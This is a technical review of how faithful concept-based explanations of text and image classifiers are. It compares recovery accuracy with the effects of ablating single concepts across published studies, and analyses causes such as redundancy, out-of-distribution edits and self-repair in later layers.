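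They compared the replacements on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. They ablated 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zeroing did, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. On this evidence, most of what the standard ablations measured was spoofing. Whole components of a text generator are very different from concepts in a classifier, so the percentages probably don't carry over, but spoofing can also inflate the measured effect of removing a concept.

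Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant to replace a component with if everything after that component is linear and the experimenter measures squared error. These conditions nearly hold for the logits when the edit is made just before a classifier's output. Setting an ICA score to zero there is therefore close to the mildest ablation available, which may be part of the reason ICA's effects look so small. Spoofing is unlikely to be the reason, since it usually makes effects look larger.

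### Editing the reconstruction or the original

Papers use the word "ablation" for two operations. To see the difference, split the hidden state into the part that the concepts rebuild and the part that they miss:

h = ĥ + e

In the first operation, the experimenter discards e, rebuilds the state without concept j, and compares the result with the full reconstruction. Le Bail and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use this operation. In the second, the experimenter rebuilds the state without concept j, adds e back, and compares the result with the original hidden state. If the decoder is linear, this amounts to subtracting the concept's direction, multiplied by its score, from h. The second operation also works with a trained non-linear decoder, although the concept then has no single direction to subtract.

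Recent work on language models commonly uses the second method. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) subtract the contributions of chosen features directly from the original state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets a feature's score to zero and leaves e unchanged, which is equivalent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains that without e, reconstruction errors would spread to later layers and could change the output by themselves.

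The two operations can produce different labels even when the reconstruction preserves the original decision. Suppose World leads Sports by 3.0 logits in the original state but by only 1.0 in the reconstruction. The article still counts as recovered, since World wins in both. Suppose also that the World concept contributes 2.0 logits to the lead. If the final layer is linear, removing the concept reduces the lead by 2.0 in either state. Ablating it in the reconstruction therefore puts World 1.0 behind and flips the label, while subtracting it from the original state leaves World 1.0 ahead. The results differ because the reconstruction had already lost 2.0 logits of World's lead before the concept was removed.

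The difference could be large for sparse autoencoders. Le Bail and colleagues use an autoencoder for BERT with 1,536 directions and, during evaluation, set all but the 20 or fewer selected ones to zero. If some of the discarded directions also support the classifier's decision, ablating one of the 20 will appear to have a larger effect than it has in BERT itself.

Causal faithfulness concerns the effects that concepts have in the classifier, so editing the original state tests it more directly than ablating the reconstruction. Ablating the reconstruction shows how much the surrogate depends on the concept. This is evidence about the classifier only if the surrogate and the classifier respond similarly to the edit, which recovery accuracy doesn't test. However, editing the original state may not remove the concept completely, because e may still contain traces of it.

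### States the classifier has never seen

Both operations may produce hidden states that no real input produces. The main objection to ablation tests is that a network's behaviour on such states may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real inputs.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held enough information to classify most of the images, so much of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the classifier. Removing 90% of an image is a much larger change than removing one concept out of 20, but the experiment shows that a drop in accuracy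 can greatly overstate how much useful information was removed.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in confidence. They object that the size of the drop may reflect things that nobody expects an explanation to include. For example, BERT could be trained to rate the sentiment of single words, and a rating could then be explained by replacing the word with a placeholder token that never appeared in training. The model would have learned nothing about the placeholder, so its response would depend largely on its starting weights and training settings. Its response to a hidden state far from any that training produced could depend on the same things.

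Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests of concept explanations. They argue that nobody knows which replacement value fully removes a concept without disturbing the others, and that nothing guarantees the edited state will resemble a real one. They also cite work in which an attacker altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features, so that tests using such inputs missed it. Their evidence comes mostly from research on input features, and they extend it to concepts by analogy. The analogy is fair, but it doesn't show how much distortion ablating a single concept causes.

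The distortion also depends on where the network is cut. If only a linear layer remains after the cut, the effect of an edit on the logits follows exactly from the weights, and the layer applies the same linear map to unfamiliar states as to familiar ones. Pythia-1B and the other text generators in Le Bail and colleagues' study still have a whole transformer block to run after the cut, so the objection is stronger for them, and stronger still for cuts at earlier layers.

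### Ways to limit the problem

Resampling may not solve this problem, because a score taken from a real input can still form an unrealistic combination with the other scores. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside any region except a box aligned with the axes.

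Statistically independent concepts would be another exception, since the other scores then carry no information about this one, and a randomly drawn score fits with them as well as the original. ICA aims to find independent concepts, and to the extent that it succeeds, resampling a concept's scores gives reconstructions as realistic as the original ones.

One could also draw the new score only from inputs whose other scores are similar. Li and Janson explain that this doesn't help much inside a network, because the values of most units can be predicted almost perfectly from the others. The replacement would be nearly identical to the original, so the test would remove almost nothing. They conclude that nearly any internal intervention takes the network outside its usual range of activations, and that it is more useful to ask whether the intervention passes misleading information to later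 layers.

Grant and colleagues similarly distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that real inputs never activate. In their experiments, reconstructions from sparse autoencoders also fell outside the natural range. The objection therefore applies to recovery accuracy as well, so someone who gives up ablation because of it should also be wary of using reconstruction to test completeness.

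Measuring how far an edited state lies from real ones is not a reliable safeguard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then swapped information between hidden states and checked which swaps produced the expected answer only because of an added pathway. On one of their two main tasks, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these swaps. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on unusual activity in individual units. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, about 30% did. The results suggest that the problem is rare in some models and serious in others, although the check can miss pathways whose units each stay within their normal range, and ablation may behave differently from swapping.

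Concept erasure uses labels that mark which inputs contain a concept. It makes the smallest change to the hidden states, in squared distance, that leaves them uncorrelated with those labels. This removes linear traces of the concept that would remain after removing a single direction, but non-linear traces can survive. The need for labels is also a limitation, because people use post-hoc extractors partly to avoid collecting them.

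Retraining a model on inputs with features removed makes such inputs familiar to it, but Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that this means evaluating a different model from the one being explained. They also acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of a feature is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that their benchmark also has a persistent bias involving the blurriness of the explanations. Hase and colleagues instead include inputs with missing words in the original training, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on average. In one of their tests, deleting the words that a random search had identified as important lowered the model's confidence by up to 24 points less than in an ordinary model. Some of that difference is presumably distortion that the training removed. But the training also teaches the model to predict without the missing words,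 so the smaller effects may be accurate for the new model but not for the ordinary one.

All of these remedies have problems, but without intervention there is no way to establish whether a classifier uses a concept. A classifier uses a concept if changing the concept would change its output. If two concepts always appear together in the data, observation cannot show which one matters, and a surrogate could match every output using the wrong one. Reading the effect from the weights of a linear layer still relies on the idea of intervention, because it calculates the result of one without running it. Editing the text is also an intervention. Kumar and Ahuja's SURF avoids unfamiliar states, but it measures how well an explanation predicts the output, not whether the classifier uses a concept.

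Ablation can also have useful, predictable results. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that ablating features people judged to be spurious worked significantly better than ablating neurons for controlling what a model could rely on. This would be surprising if ablated states mostly produced nonsense.

As a control, *Decodability is Not Causality* also ablates an equal number of random features. If both ablations have about the same effect, it probably comes from disturbing the network, whichever features are removed. However, a random direction can be too weak a control. Near the output of a four-class classifier with 768 dimensions, only about three dimensions matter, and a random direction has on average just 0.4% of its squared length in them, so removing almost any concept would have a larger effect. A better control edits the state by the same distance along a direction in which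 real hidden states vary.

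## The gap in published comparisons

Two studies of text classifiers measured both recovery accuracy and the effect of removing concepts, using the same sets of concepts for both measures. In both studies, some methods produce concepts that preserve nearly all of a classifier's decisions, even though removing those concepts one at a time has little effect.

### Ten concepts per classifier

Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts from the penultimate layer of each classifier, using IMDB film reviews and AG News articles. Their 2023 preprint covers a six-layer transformer trained from scratch, BERT and T5. The 2024 version adds the larger Llama-7B, which they prompted with examples instead of fine-tuning. They compared HI-Concept with PCA, k-means, ConceptSHAP and β-TCVAE, an autoencoder trained to keep its dimensions statistically independent.

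Each cell below gives the recovery accuracy in percent, then its average change in percentage points when one concept is removed. The figures come from the 2024 version.

| Method | IMDB, BERT | AG News, BERT | AG News, small transformer | IMDB, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 96.68 / 0.02 | 99.79 / 0.01 | 99.99 / 0.03 | 95.15 / 0.03 |
| K-means | 98.69 / 0.97 | 86.83 / 7.15 | 98.16 / 0.07 | 15.31 / 0.00 |
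| β-TCVAE | 93.86 / 4.05 | 92.30 / 5.32 | 98.91 / 6.62 | 20.56 / 0.15 |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.84 / 0.06 | 93.46 / 4.44 | 73.01 / 0.00 | 18.83 / 1.60 |
| HI-Concept | 92.97 / 8.99 | 99.90 / 10.54 | 99.50 / 7.12 | 87.87 / 28.69 |

PCA has the widest gap between reconstruction accuracy and causal effect. On AG News with the small transformer, PCA's ten directions recover 99.99% of decisions, but removing one changes accuracy by only 0.03 points on average. Even if a single direction accounted for the whole effect, removing it would change accuracy by only 0.3 points.

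The size of the difference between HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP depends on the measure. On IMDB with BERT, HI-Concept's accuracy change is 150 times ConceptSHAP's, but its average impact, which measures changes in probability, is only twice as large (0.099 against 0.050). Removing a ConceptSHAP concept changes the probabilities, but either the label seldom changes, or changes towards BERT's own decisions offset changes away from them.

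PCA's effects are so small that they are hard to reconcile with another of the paper's experiments, so I would treat them with some caution.

That experiment adds concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. On AG News with T5, the first PCA concept alone recovers 97.4% of decisions, and adding the other nine never changes the result by more than two articles in 7,600. Yet removing a PCA concept in the same setting changes accuracy by only 0.01 points on average, so removing the first one lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Because PCA's scores are uncorrelated, it is odd that the first concept is enough on its own but can also be removed with almost no effect. Perhaps T5's remaining layers can recover the class from several directions, or perhaps the removal step did not work as intended for PCA.

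HI-Concept has the largest accuracy change in all eight combinations of dataset and classifier. It also has the highest recovery accuracy in four of them, but the lowest of the five methods on IMDB with BERT. For T5 and Llama, recovery accuracy varies widely between methods because most of the alternatives fail to reproduce the classifier's decisions. On AG News, for example, ConceptSHAP recovers 17.01% of Llama's decisions and β-TCVAE recovers 1.27%.

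Several figures changed between the two versions. For IMDB with BERT, Zhao and colleagues' preprint reported that HI-Concept had a recovery accuracy of 94.53% and an accuracy change of 9.47 points, close to the later 92.97% and 8.99 points. With T5, the accuracy change rose from 38.34 to 62.47 points on IMDB and from 52.20 to 72.37 points on AG News. These increases of more than 20 points suggest that the size of an effect is sensitive to the training run or its settings.

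ConceptSHAP's recovery accuracy on IMDB with T5 fell from 60.20% in the preprint to 0.00% in the revision, but its accuracy change stayed at 20.21 points. If the surrogate recovers no decisions, removals cannot lower its accuracy, so the 20.21 was probably carried over by mistake.

### Twenty concepts on seven language models

Le Bail and colleagues ran the larger comparison, using 20 concepts, four datasets and seven models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. The datasets were IMDB, AG News and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment. The table averages their results over the seven models, with the lowest and highest single-model results in brackets. The flip rates are conditional, so they count only texts on which the removed concept was active.

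| Method | Recovery accuracy (%) | Conditional flip rate (%) | Texts on which a concept is active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2 (93.6–99.8) | 3.1 (2.4–3.7) | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8 (89.2–98.0) | 3.4 (0.5–6.6) | 32 |
| Ordinary SAE | 94.9 (88.9–98.5) | 6.9 (2.0–16.0) | 30 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9 (95.9–98.4) | 13.4 (9.9–17.6) | 9 |
| HI-Concept | 99.2 (98.3–99.7) | 21.0 (7.3–33.8) | 51 |

Recovery accuracy says little about which method has influential concepts. On DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, all five methods recover between 98.0% and 99.8% of decisions, while their flip rates run from 0.5% to 33.8%. Individual datasets give even starker contrasts:

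- ConceptSHAP on IMDB with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recovers 99.74% of decisions and has a flip rate of 0.00%.
- HI-Concept on AG News with DeBERTa recovers 99.91% and has a flip rate of 81.32%.
- HI-Concept on IMDB with Llama recovers 99.58% and has a flip rate of 0.48%.

The Llama result shows that even a method trained to produce large effects sometimes fails to produce them. On the same reviews, HI-Concept's flip rate with GPT-J is 59.33%, more than 100 times its rate with Llama, although recovery accuracy differs by less than half a point between the two models.

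These results provide no evidence of a trade-off between recovery accuracy and effect size. HI-Concept ranks first on both measures for three of the seven models. For BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-J, it has the highest flip rate and comes within 0.2 points of the best recovery accuracy. ClassifSAE and the ordinary SAE have higher flip rates than HI-Concept only on Llama.

HI-Concept still ranks first when flip rates are averaged over all texts, but the order of the other methods changes. Multiplying each model's flip rate by the share of texts on which concepts are active gives a global flip rate of roughly 10% for HI-Concept, 3.1% for ICA, about 2.5% for the ordinary SAE, and just over 1% for ClassifSAE and ConceptSHAP.

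The same conversion explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. For HI-Concept on AG News with BERT, Le Bail and colleagues report a flip rate of 53.03%, while Zhao and colleagues report an accuracy change of 10.54 points. But the concepts in Le Bail and colleagues' study are active on only a third of the articles, so the global flip rate is about 18%. The remaining difference could easily come from the number of concepts or the training run.

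### How coherent the concepts are

HI-Concept does worse on coherence, meaning how much the texts that share a concept have in common. Le Bail and colleagues measure this with a score they call ConceptSim. For each concept, they split the test texts into those with high and low concept scores and keep the high group. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each of these texts into a vector e(s) that represents its meaning. ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different texts in the group:

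ConceptSim = average of cos(e(s), e(s′))

A method's overall score combines its concepts, weighting each by its number of pairs, and is standardized using the mean and spread of similarities in the whole dataset. A score of 0 means that texts sharing a concept are no more alike than texts in general.

The standardized scores, averaged over the seven models, are 0.41 for ClassifSAE, 0.28 for ConceptSHAP, 0.19 for the ordinary SAE, 0.12 for HI-Concept and 0.02 for ICA. HI-Concept is built on ConceptSHAP but scores below it for every model. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that causal effect trades off against interpretability.

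The evidence for that trade-off is fairly weak. ClassifSAE has the most coherent concepts and the second-highest conditional flip rate, while ICA is last on both. The comparison between HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP is closer to a controlled test, but the two also use different thresholds for setting weak concept scores to zero: 0.05 for HI-Concept and between 0.1 and 0.3 for ConceptSHAP. Le Bail and colleagues note that a higher threshold makes concepts sparser and probably easier to interpret, so the threshold may account for some of the difference.

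ConceptSim also gives higher scores to concepts about a topic. A concept for disappointment might be active on reviews of a horror film and a romantic comedy, whose Sentence-BERT embeddings could be quite different. On IMDB, the unstandardized scores lie between 0.29 and 0.31 for every method and model, so they barely distinguish the methods.

A small human study suggests the opposite. Zhao and colleagues asked four PhD students to predict BERT's labels for AG News articles. The students were right 72.5% of the time without help, 68.5% with ConceptSHAP's explanations and 80.5% with HI-Concept's. However, the students saw the same articles each time and got HI-Concept's explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

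### What the averages and settings conceal

An average over 20 concepts can hide one that matters a lot. On IMDB with BERT, ICA's average flip rate is 2.78%, which adds up to 55.6% over the 20 concepts. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so removing the only concept that carried sentiment would flip about half of the decisions. The average is therefore what one would expect if one concept were decisive and the other 19 had almost no effect. The totals for the other six models on IMDB, between 41% and 74%, are compatible with a similar pattern.

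On AG News with BERT, the flip rates of the 20 concepts add up to only 11.4%, so none of them can be decisive. But that setting is an extreme case of the gap, since its average of 0.57% is the lowest ICA result in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Publishing the flip rate of each concept would show how often there is a decisive concept despite a low average.

Zhao and colleagues discard HI-Concept's concepts whose impact is close to zero, which raises the method's average impact. They apparently did not filter ConceptSHAP's concepts in the same way, since their examples include one with an impact of 0.000.

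The recovery accuracies in the larger study are similar partly because Le Bail and colleagues chose settings that kept recovery accuracy above 80%, and tuned for causal effect and coherence within that limit. If a method could have produced larger effects at 70% recovery, the comparison would not show them. The ordinary SAE on tweet sentiment with Llama still fell below the limit, recovering 70.50% of decisions with a flip rate of about 29%.

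Both studies used a single random seed for their main results, and both cut the network near its output, where reconstruction is easiest. The preprint also reports results for HI-Concept at earlier layers of BERT on AG News, where its average impact was around 0.150, compared with 0.058 at the penultimate layer, and recovery accuracy stayed close to 100%. Concepts from the earlier layers describe single words or word pieces, while those from the penultimate layer describe whole articles, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the small effects near the output may not be typical of the whole network.

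Both studies also ablated the reconstruction, so the effects they report are those in the surrogate, which may differ from those in the classifier. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that a small reconstruction error guarantees a small output error, provided the upper part of the classifier does not amplify changes too much. This guarantee applies to the full set of concepts and does not cover the effect of removing one of them.

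### Images and other recent comparisons

On images, Bhusal and colleagues compared their method FACE with ICE and CRAFT, two other extractors based on non-negative matrix factorization. They used 25 concepts, two classifiers and three datasets, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives their results for the image classifier ResNet-34 on ImageNet. KL divergence measures how much reconstruction changes the class probabilities, with 0 meaning no change. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as concepts are removed in order of importance.

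| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

ICE has the smallest squared error and the lowest deletion score in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. FACE, which is trained to preserve the class probabilities, has the lowest KL divergence and the highest deletion score in all six. As with HI-Concept, the method that reproduces the output well also has influential concepts, while reproducing the hidden state well does not guarantee either.

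The deletion score measures accuracy as concepts are removed cumulatively, so it is not a substitute for a flip rate. If two concepts can each stand in for the other, removing either one alone would have no effect, but removing both would lower accuracy. The score also depends on whether the method ranks its concepts correctly.

FACE's results on CelebA, a dataset of faces that Bhusal and colleagues sorted into four classes, show a gap similar to the one in text classifiers. Adding concepts to an empty hidden state restores accuracy quickly, with a score of 0.971, but the deletion score is only 0.635. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes.

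Other work from 2026 tests removal in ways that are hard to compare with the text studies. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) removes concepts from a model that predicts patient deaths. Removing the 26 concepts ranked most important, out of 64 selected, shifted the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random. The ranking is therefore informative, but the experiment does not measure each concept's effect alone. *SCoCCA* (2026) removes single concepts from representations of ImageNet pictures, but it measures the effect on a classifier trained separately for the purpose. Its results therefore concern what the representations contain more than how an existing classifier reaches its decisions.

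## Why removing one concept from a complete set can change little

Completeness and the effect of removing one concept can both be calculated from the same function, v(S). This is the share of decisions that the surrogate recovers when it keeps only the concepts in a set S, rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means every decision. Completeness is v(all), and the effect of removing concept j is v(all) − v(all but j). A set of 20 concepts has just over a million subsets. The completeness test evaluates v on one of them, and removing each concept in turn evaluates it on 20 more. These values constrain one another very little.

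### Two complete sets with opposite effects

Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common classes, and each of 20 concepts adds 0.5 to the chosen class's lead, for a total lead of 10. Removing any one concept leaves a lead of 9.5, so no decision changes. Any single concept is also enough to recover every decision, because it alone gives the chosen class a lead of 0.5.

In Yeh and colleagues' coin example, the classifier reports whether an odd number of coins came up heads. Knowing how all 20 coins landed is enough to recover every decision, but knowing any 19 is no better than chance. Completeness with the full set is 1, as it is for the first classifier, but removing one concept now lowers it to 0 instead of leaving it unchanged.

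Yeh and colleagues' importance measure, ConceptSHAP, gives each concept its Shapley value. To compute it, imagine adding the concepts one at a time in a random order and recording how much v rises when concept j arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

sⱼ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, and m is the number of concepts. In the first example, only the first concept added raises v, from 0 to 1. Each concept has a 1 in 20 chance of being added first, so its value is 1/20, even though ablating it has no effect. With the coins, only the last one added raises v, so each value is again 1/20.

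The effect of a single ablation is the term of this sum in which S contains all the other concepts. That term has a weight of 1/m, or 5% for 20 concepts.

A single ablation shows whether decisions stay the same when one concept is removed and all the others remain. Shapley values divide credit for the recovery among the concepts. A single ablation gives 0 for both an idle concept and a redundant one, but Shapley values can distinguish them because a concept that adds nothing to any subset gets a value of zero, while a redundant one can get a nonzero value.

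One concept can contribute more to completeness than another but have less effect on the classifier's output. On IMDB, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts, with ConceptSHAP values of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. The concept with words like "not" and "doesn't" has the highest value, although adding phrases from the concept with "awful" and "waste" lowered the classifier's scores much more. They suggest that the "not" concept adds more to completeness because it detects mildly negative reviews that the "awful" concept misses.

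The four values should add up to the completeness score of 0.97, but they add up to 0.90. Errors in fitting a decoder to each subset could account for the difference.

### Refitting the decoder after a removal

Yeh et al. define the completeness of a set of concepts using the best possible decoder for that set, so each subset needs its own decoder. Le Bail et al. and Zhao et al. instead ablate concepts but keep the decoder they fitted to the full set.

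Whether the experimenter retrains the decoder after removing a concept matters when two scores carry the same information. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are always equal and each is enough to determine the class, but the decoder uses only z₁. If the decoder stays fixed, removing z₁ reduces recovery of the class to chance, while removing z₂ has no effect. If the experimenter trains a new decoder after each removal, removing either score alone does not reduce recovery, because the new decoder can use the other.

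Refitting the decoder after removing a score shows whether the lost information is available elsewhere in the explanation, while keeping the decoder fixed shows whether the surrogate relies on that score. A perfectly refitted decoder can never do worse than the fixed one, because refitting could produce the old decoder with a constant in place of the missing score.

The published text comparisons keep the decoder fixed, so retraining can't explain their small effects. For a decision to stay the same after a concept is removed, the decoder must already use other concepts that contain the same information, because it can't learn to use them afterward.

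### When the remaining evidence agrees

If the decoder and the rest of the classifier are both linear, the effect of a removal is a matter of addition. The chosen class's lead over a rival is a constant plus one contribution from each concept:

lead = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₀

Setting concept j's score to zero removes only cⱼ. The rival overtakes only if b and the other 19 contributions sum to less than zero, meaning that the rest of the evidence already favoured the rival. A low flip rate therefore means that the rest of the evidence usually supports the decision. A single removal ought to matter for inputs like the article about Lithuania's basketball win, because removing the World concept would leave two concepts that mostly accompany Sports.

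A wide margin protects a decision from flipping only if it is large compared with the contribution of any single concept. High confidence alone is not enough. Multiplying all the logits by ten would make the classifier far more confident without changing any flip rate, because the margin and the contributions would grow by the same factor.

When an extractor spreads the evidence over many active concepts, each one tends to contribute little. ICA leaves all 20 concepts active on every input, whereas ClassifSAE has only about two of its 20 active at a time on BERT.

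The choice of axes also matters, as the earlier four-class example of complete neural collapse shows. The class means in the three informative coordinates were (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and each class's weights point in the same direction as its mean. If the three coordinates are treated as concepts, an article of the first class has logits 3, −1, −1 and −1. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes them to 2, −2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still predicts the first class.

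The same happens for every class and every coordinate, so each of the three concepts has a flip rate of zero, even though together they recover every decision. Each coordinate is the product of the other two, so any two of them identify the class. Removing two coordinates leaves two classes tied.

If we now rotate the axes so that one concept points along the first class's mean, the three concepts reconstruct every hidden state as well as before. But setting this concept to zero turns every first-class state into (0, 0, 0), which leaves all four classes tied. For a linear method like PCA or ICA, recovery accuracy depends only on the space its directions span, while the effect of an ablation also depends on where the method places its axes in that space.

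This may help to explain why ICA's average flip rate on AG News with BERT is only 0.57%. ICA looks for scores whose distribution is far from a bell curve, and scores that are always 1 or −1 are about as far from that shape as possible. Real hidden states are less regular than the example, however. The other six models must depart from the ideal case in some way, because their ICA flip rates on AG News are between 1.76% and 3.33%.

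### Redundancy and averaging

Removing one concept can have a small average effect even when the concepts are not redundant. The table compares four ways 20 concepts could recover every decision of a classifier with two equally common classes. When too little evidence remains after a removal, the surrogate assigns every input to the same class, so it is wrong half the time.

| Arrangement | Flip rate of each concept | Mean flip rate | Shapley value of each concept |
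|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts support the same class | 0% | 0% | 0.05 |
| One concept decides, 19 are idle | 50% for one, 0% for the rest | 2.5% | 1 for one, 0 for the rest |
| Each concept alone decides 5% of inputs | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Odd or even number of heads | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |

A published mean flip rate of 2.5% could come from one decisive concept and 19 that have no effect, or from 20 concepts that each matter for a few inputs. Shapley values would distinguish these two cases, but they are the same for every arrangement except the one with a single decisive concept. The flip rates of individual concepts distinguish all four arrangements.

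ICA's flip rates on IMDB average 2.6% over the seven models, which is about what one decisive concept would produce. Neural collapse could explain why there is only one, since with two classes it leaves a single informative direction.

The average would be higher if 20 independent concepts contributed equally to the decision. If their contributions are normally distributed, the lead with all 20 concepts and the lead with one removed have a correlation of √(19/20), or about 0.975. These two leads would have opposite signs about 7% of the time, so removing any one concept would flip about 7% of decisions.

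If one concept is decisive, single ablations identify it correctly and only the average effect is misleading. Single ablations understate how much each concept contributes if the concepts are redundant.

### What the reconstruction missed

When an experimenter edits the original hidden state, the part that the concepts did not reconstruct remains and can preserve the decision. In the earlier example, World led by 3.0 logits, and the reconstruction accounted for only 1.0 of that lead. If the decoder's constant favours neither class, removing every concept from the original state would still leave World ahead by 2.0 logits.

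A set of concepts can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary, because the part of the state that the concepts don't capture may also support the decision. Subtracting all the concepts at once, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, tests this directly. The uncaptured part cannot explain the small effects that Le Bail and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues report, because both discard it before they ablate anything.

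### Later layers that compensate

The addition above assumes that nothing after the cut reacts to an ablation, but later layers in a deep network can. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. Their main results concern attention layers, which move information between words.

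They then compared two effects on the logit of the model's preferred next word. The direct effect is the change that the layer's own output causes when everything else in the network stays fixed. The total effect also includes the changes that follow in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output.

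In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's logit, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 1.0 logits appears to contribute only 0.3 when ablated.

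At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model compensated even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes restoring more than the ablation had removed. Possibly 30% of it came from layer normalization, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division scales up whatever remains.

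Normalization can hide an ablation's effect on the probabilities, but it can do little to prevent the predicted label from changing. Apart from constant terms, it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which preserves their order.

Some compensation may be part of how these networks normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) first examined seven families of language models without ablating anything. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. They then found that doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the contribution made the next layer add something in the missing direction, most strongly in the earlier layers. Patrawala and colleagues note that this response to removal may come from a separate mechanism,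 and that such a large change puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a simple model in which a backup switches on when the original value is disturbed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes this. Based on graded interventions in four instruction-tuned models and GPT-2 small, it argues that the compensating response is always present and grows in proportion to the disturbance. Zero, mean and resampled ablations would then be the same intervention at different strengths. If so, a milder ablation will not avoid the problem, because the network offsets the same proportion of a small change as of a large one.

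These experiments all used text generators, and most removed whole layers or heads. Ablating a concept near a classifier's output leaves much less later computation that could compensate for the change. All of Le Bail and colleagues' seven models except BERT and DeBERTa run one more transformer block after the ablation. If that block did much to repair the ablations, flip rates should be lower in those five models. For ICA they are slightly higher, between 2.9% and 3.7%, compared with 2.5% for BERT and 2.4% for DeBERTa. The models differ in many other ways, but this comparison gives no reason to think that self-repair is the main cause of the small effects. Self-repair would be a more serious concern for concepts from earlier layers.

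### Telling the causes apart

Each mechanism predicts a different result when the experimenter goes beyond average single ablations.

| Possible cause of a small average effect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| One decisive concept among idle ones | One high flip rate and many near zero |
| Redundant concepts | Low individual flip rates but a large effect when removed together |
| Evidence outside the reconstruction | Decisions survive when all concepts are subtracted from the original state |
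| Compensation by later layers | The effect grows when later layers are held at their original outputs |

Le Bail and colleagues tested for redundancy by removing concepts in groups. They used Pythia-1B on AG News and assigned each concept to the class on which its average score was highest relative to its average over all articles. For each class, they ranked the assigned concepts by average score and removed the top 25%, 50%, 70% and 100%, leaving the other classes' concepts in place. At each step they measured the change in accuracy and averaged it over the four classes.

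With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as more concepts were removed. With the ordinary sparse autoencoder, it fell less at first than with the other methods, but the total drop caught up with ClassifSAE's once the whole group was removed. The two methods had differed widely when concepts were removed one at a time. On the same model and dataset, the conditional flip rate was 2.87% for the ordinary autoencoder and 22.10% for ClassifSAE.

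Le Bail and colleagues attribute the pattern to correlation. The ordinary autoencoder's concepts for a class tend to activate together, and with similar strength, on articles of that class, so the remaining concepts can support the decision until the last one is removed. ClassifSAE's concepts for a class are less correlated, so each removal takes away something the others don't supply.

This is the most direct evidence that redundancy contributes to the gap, although it comes from one model and one dataset. Removing several concepts at once also moves the hidden state further from real ones, which could add to the later losses. Removing random groups of the same number of concepts would help control for that.

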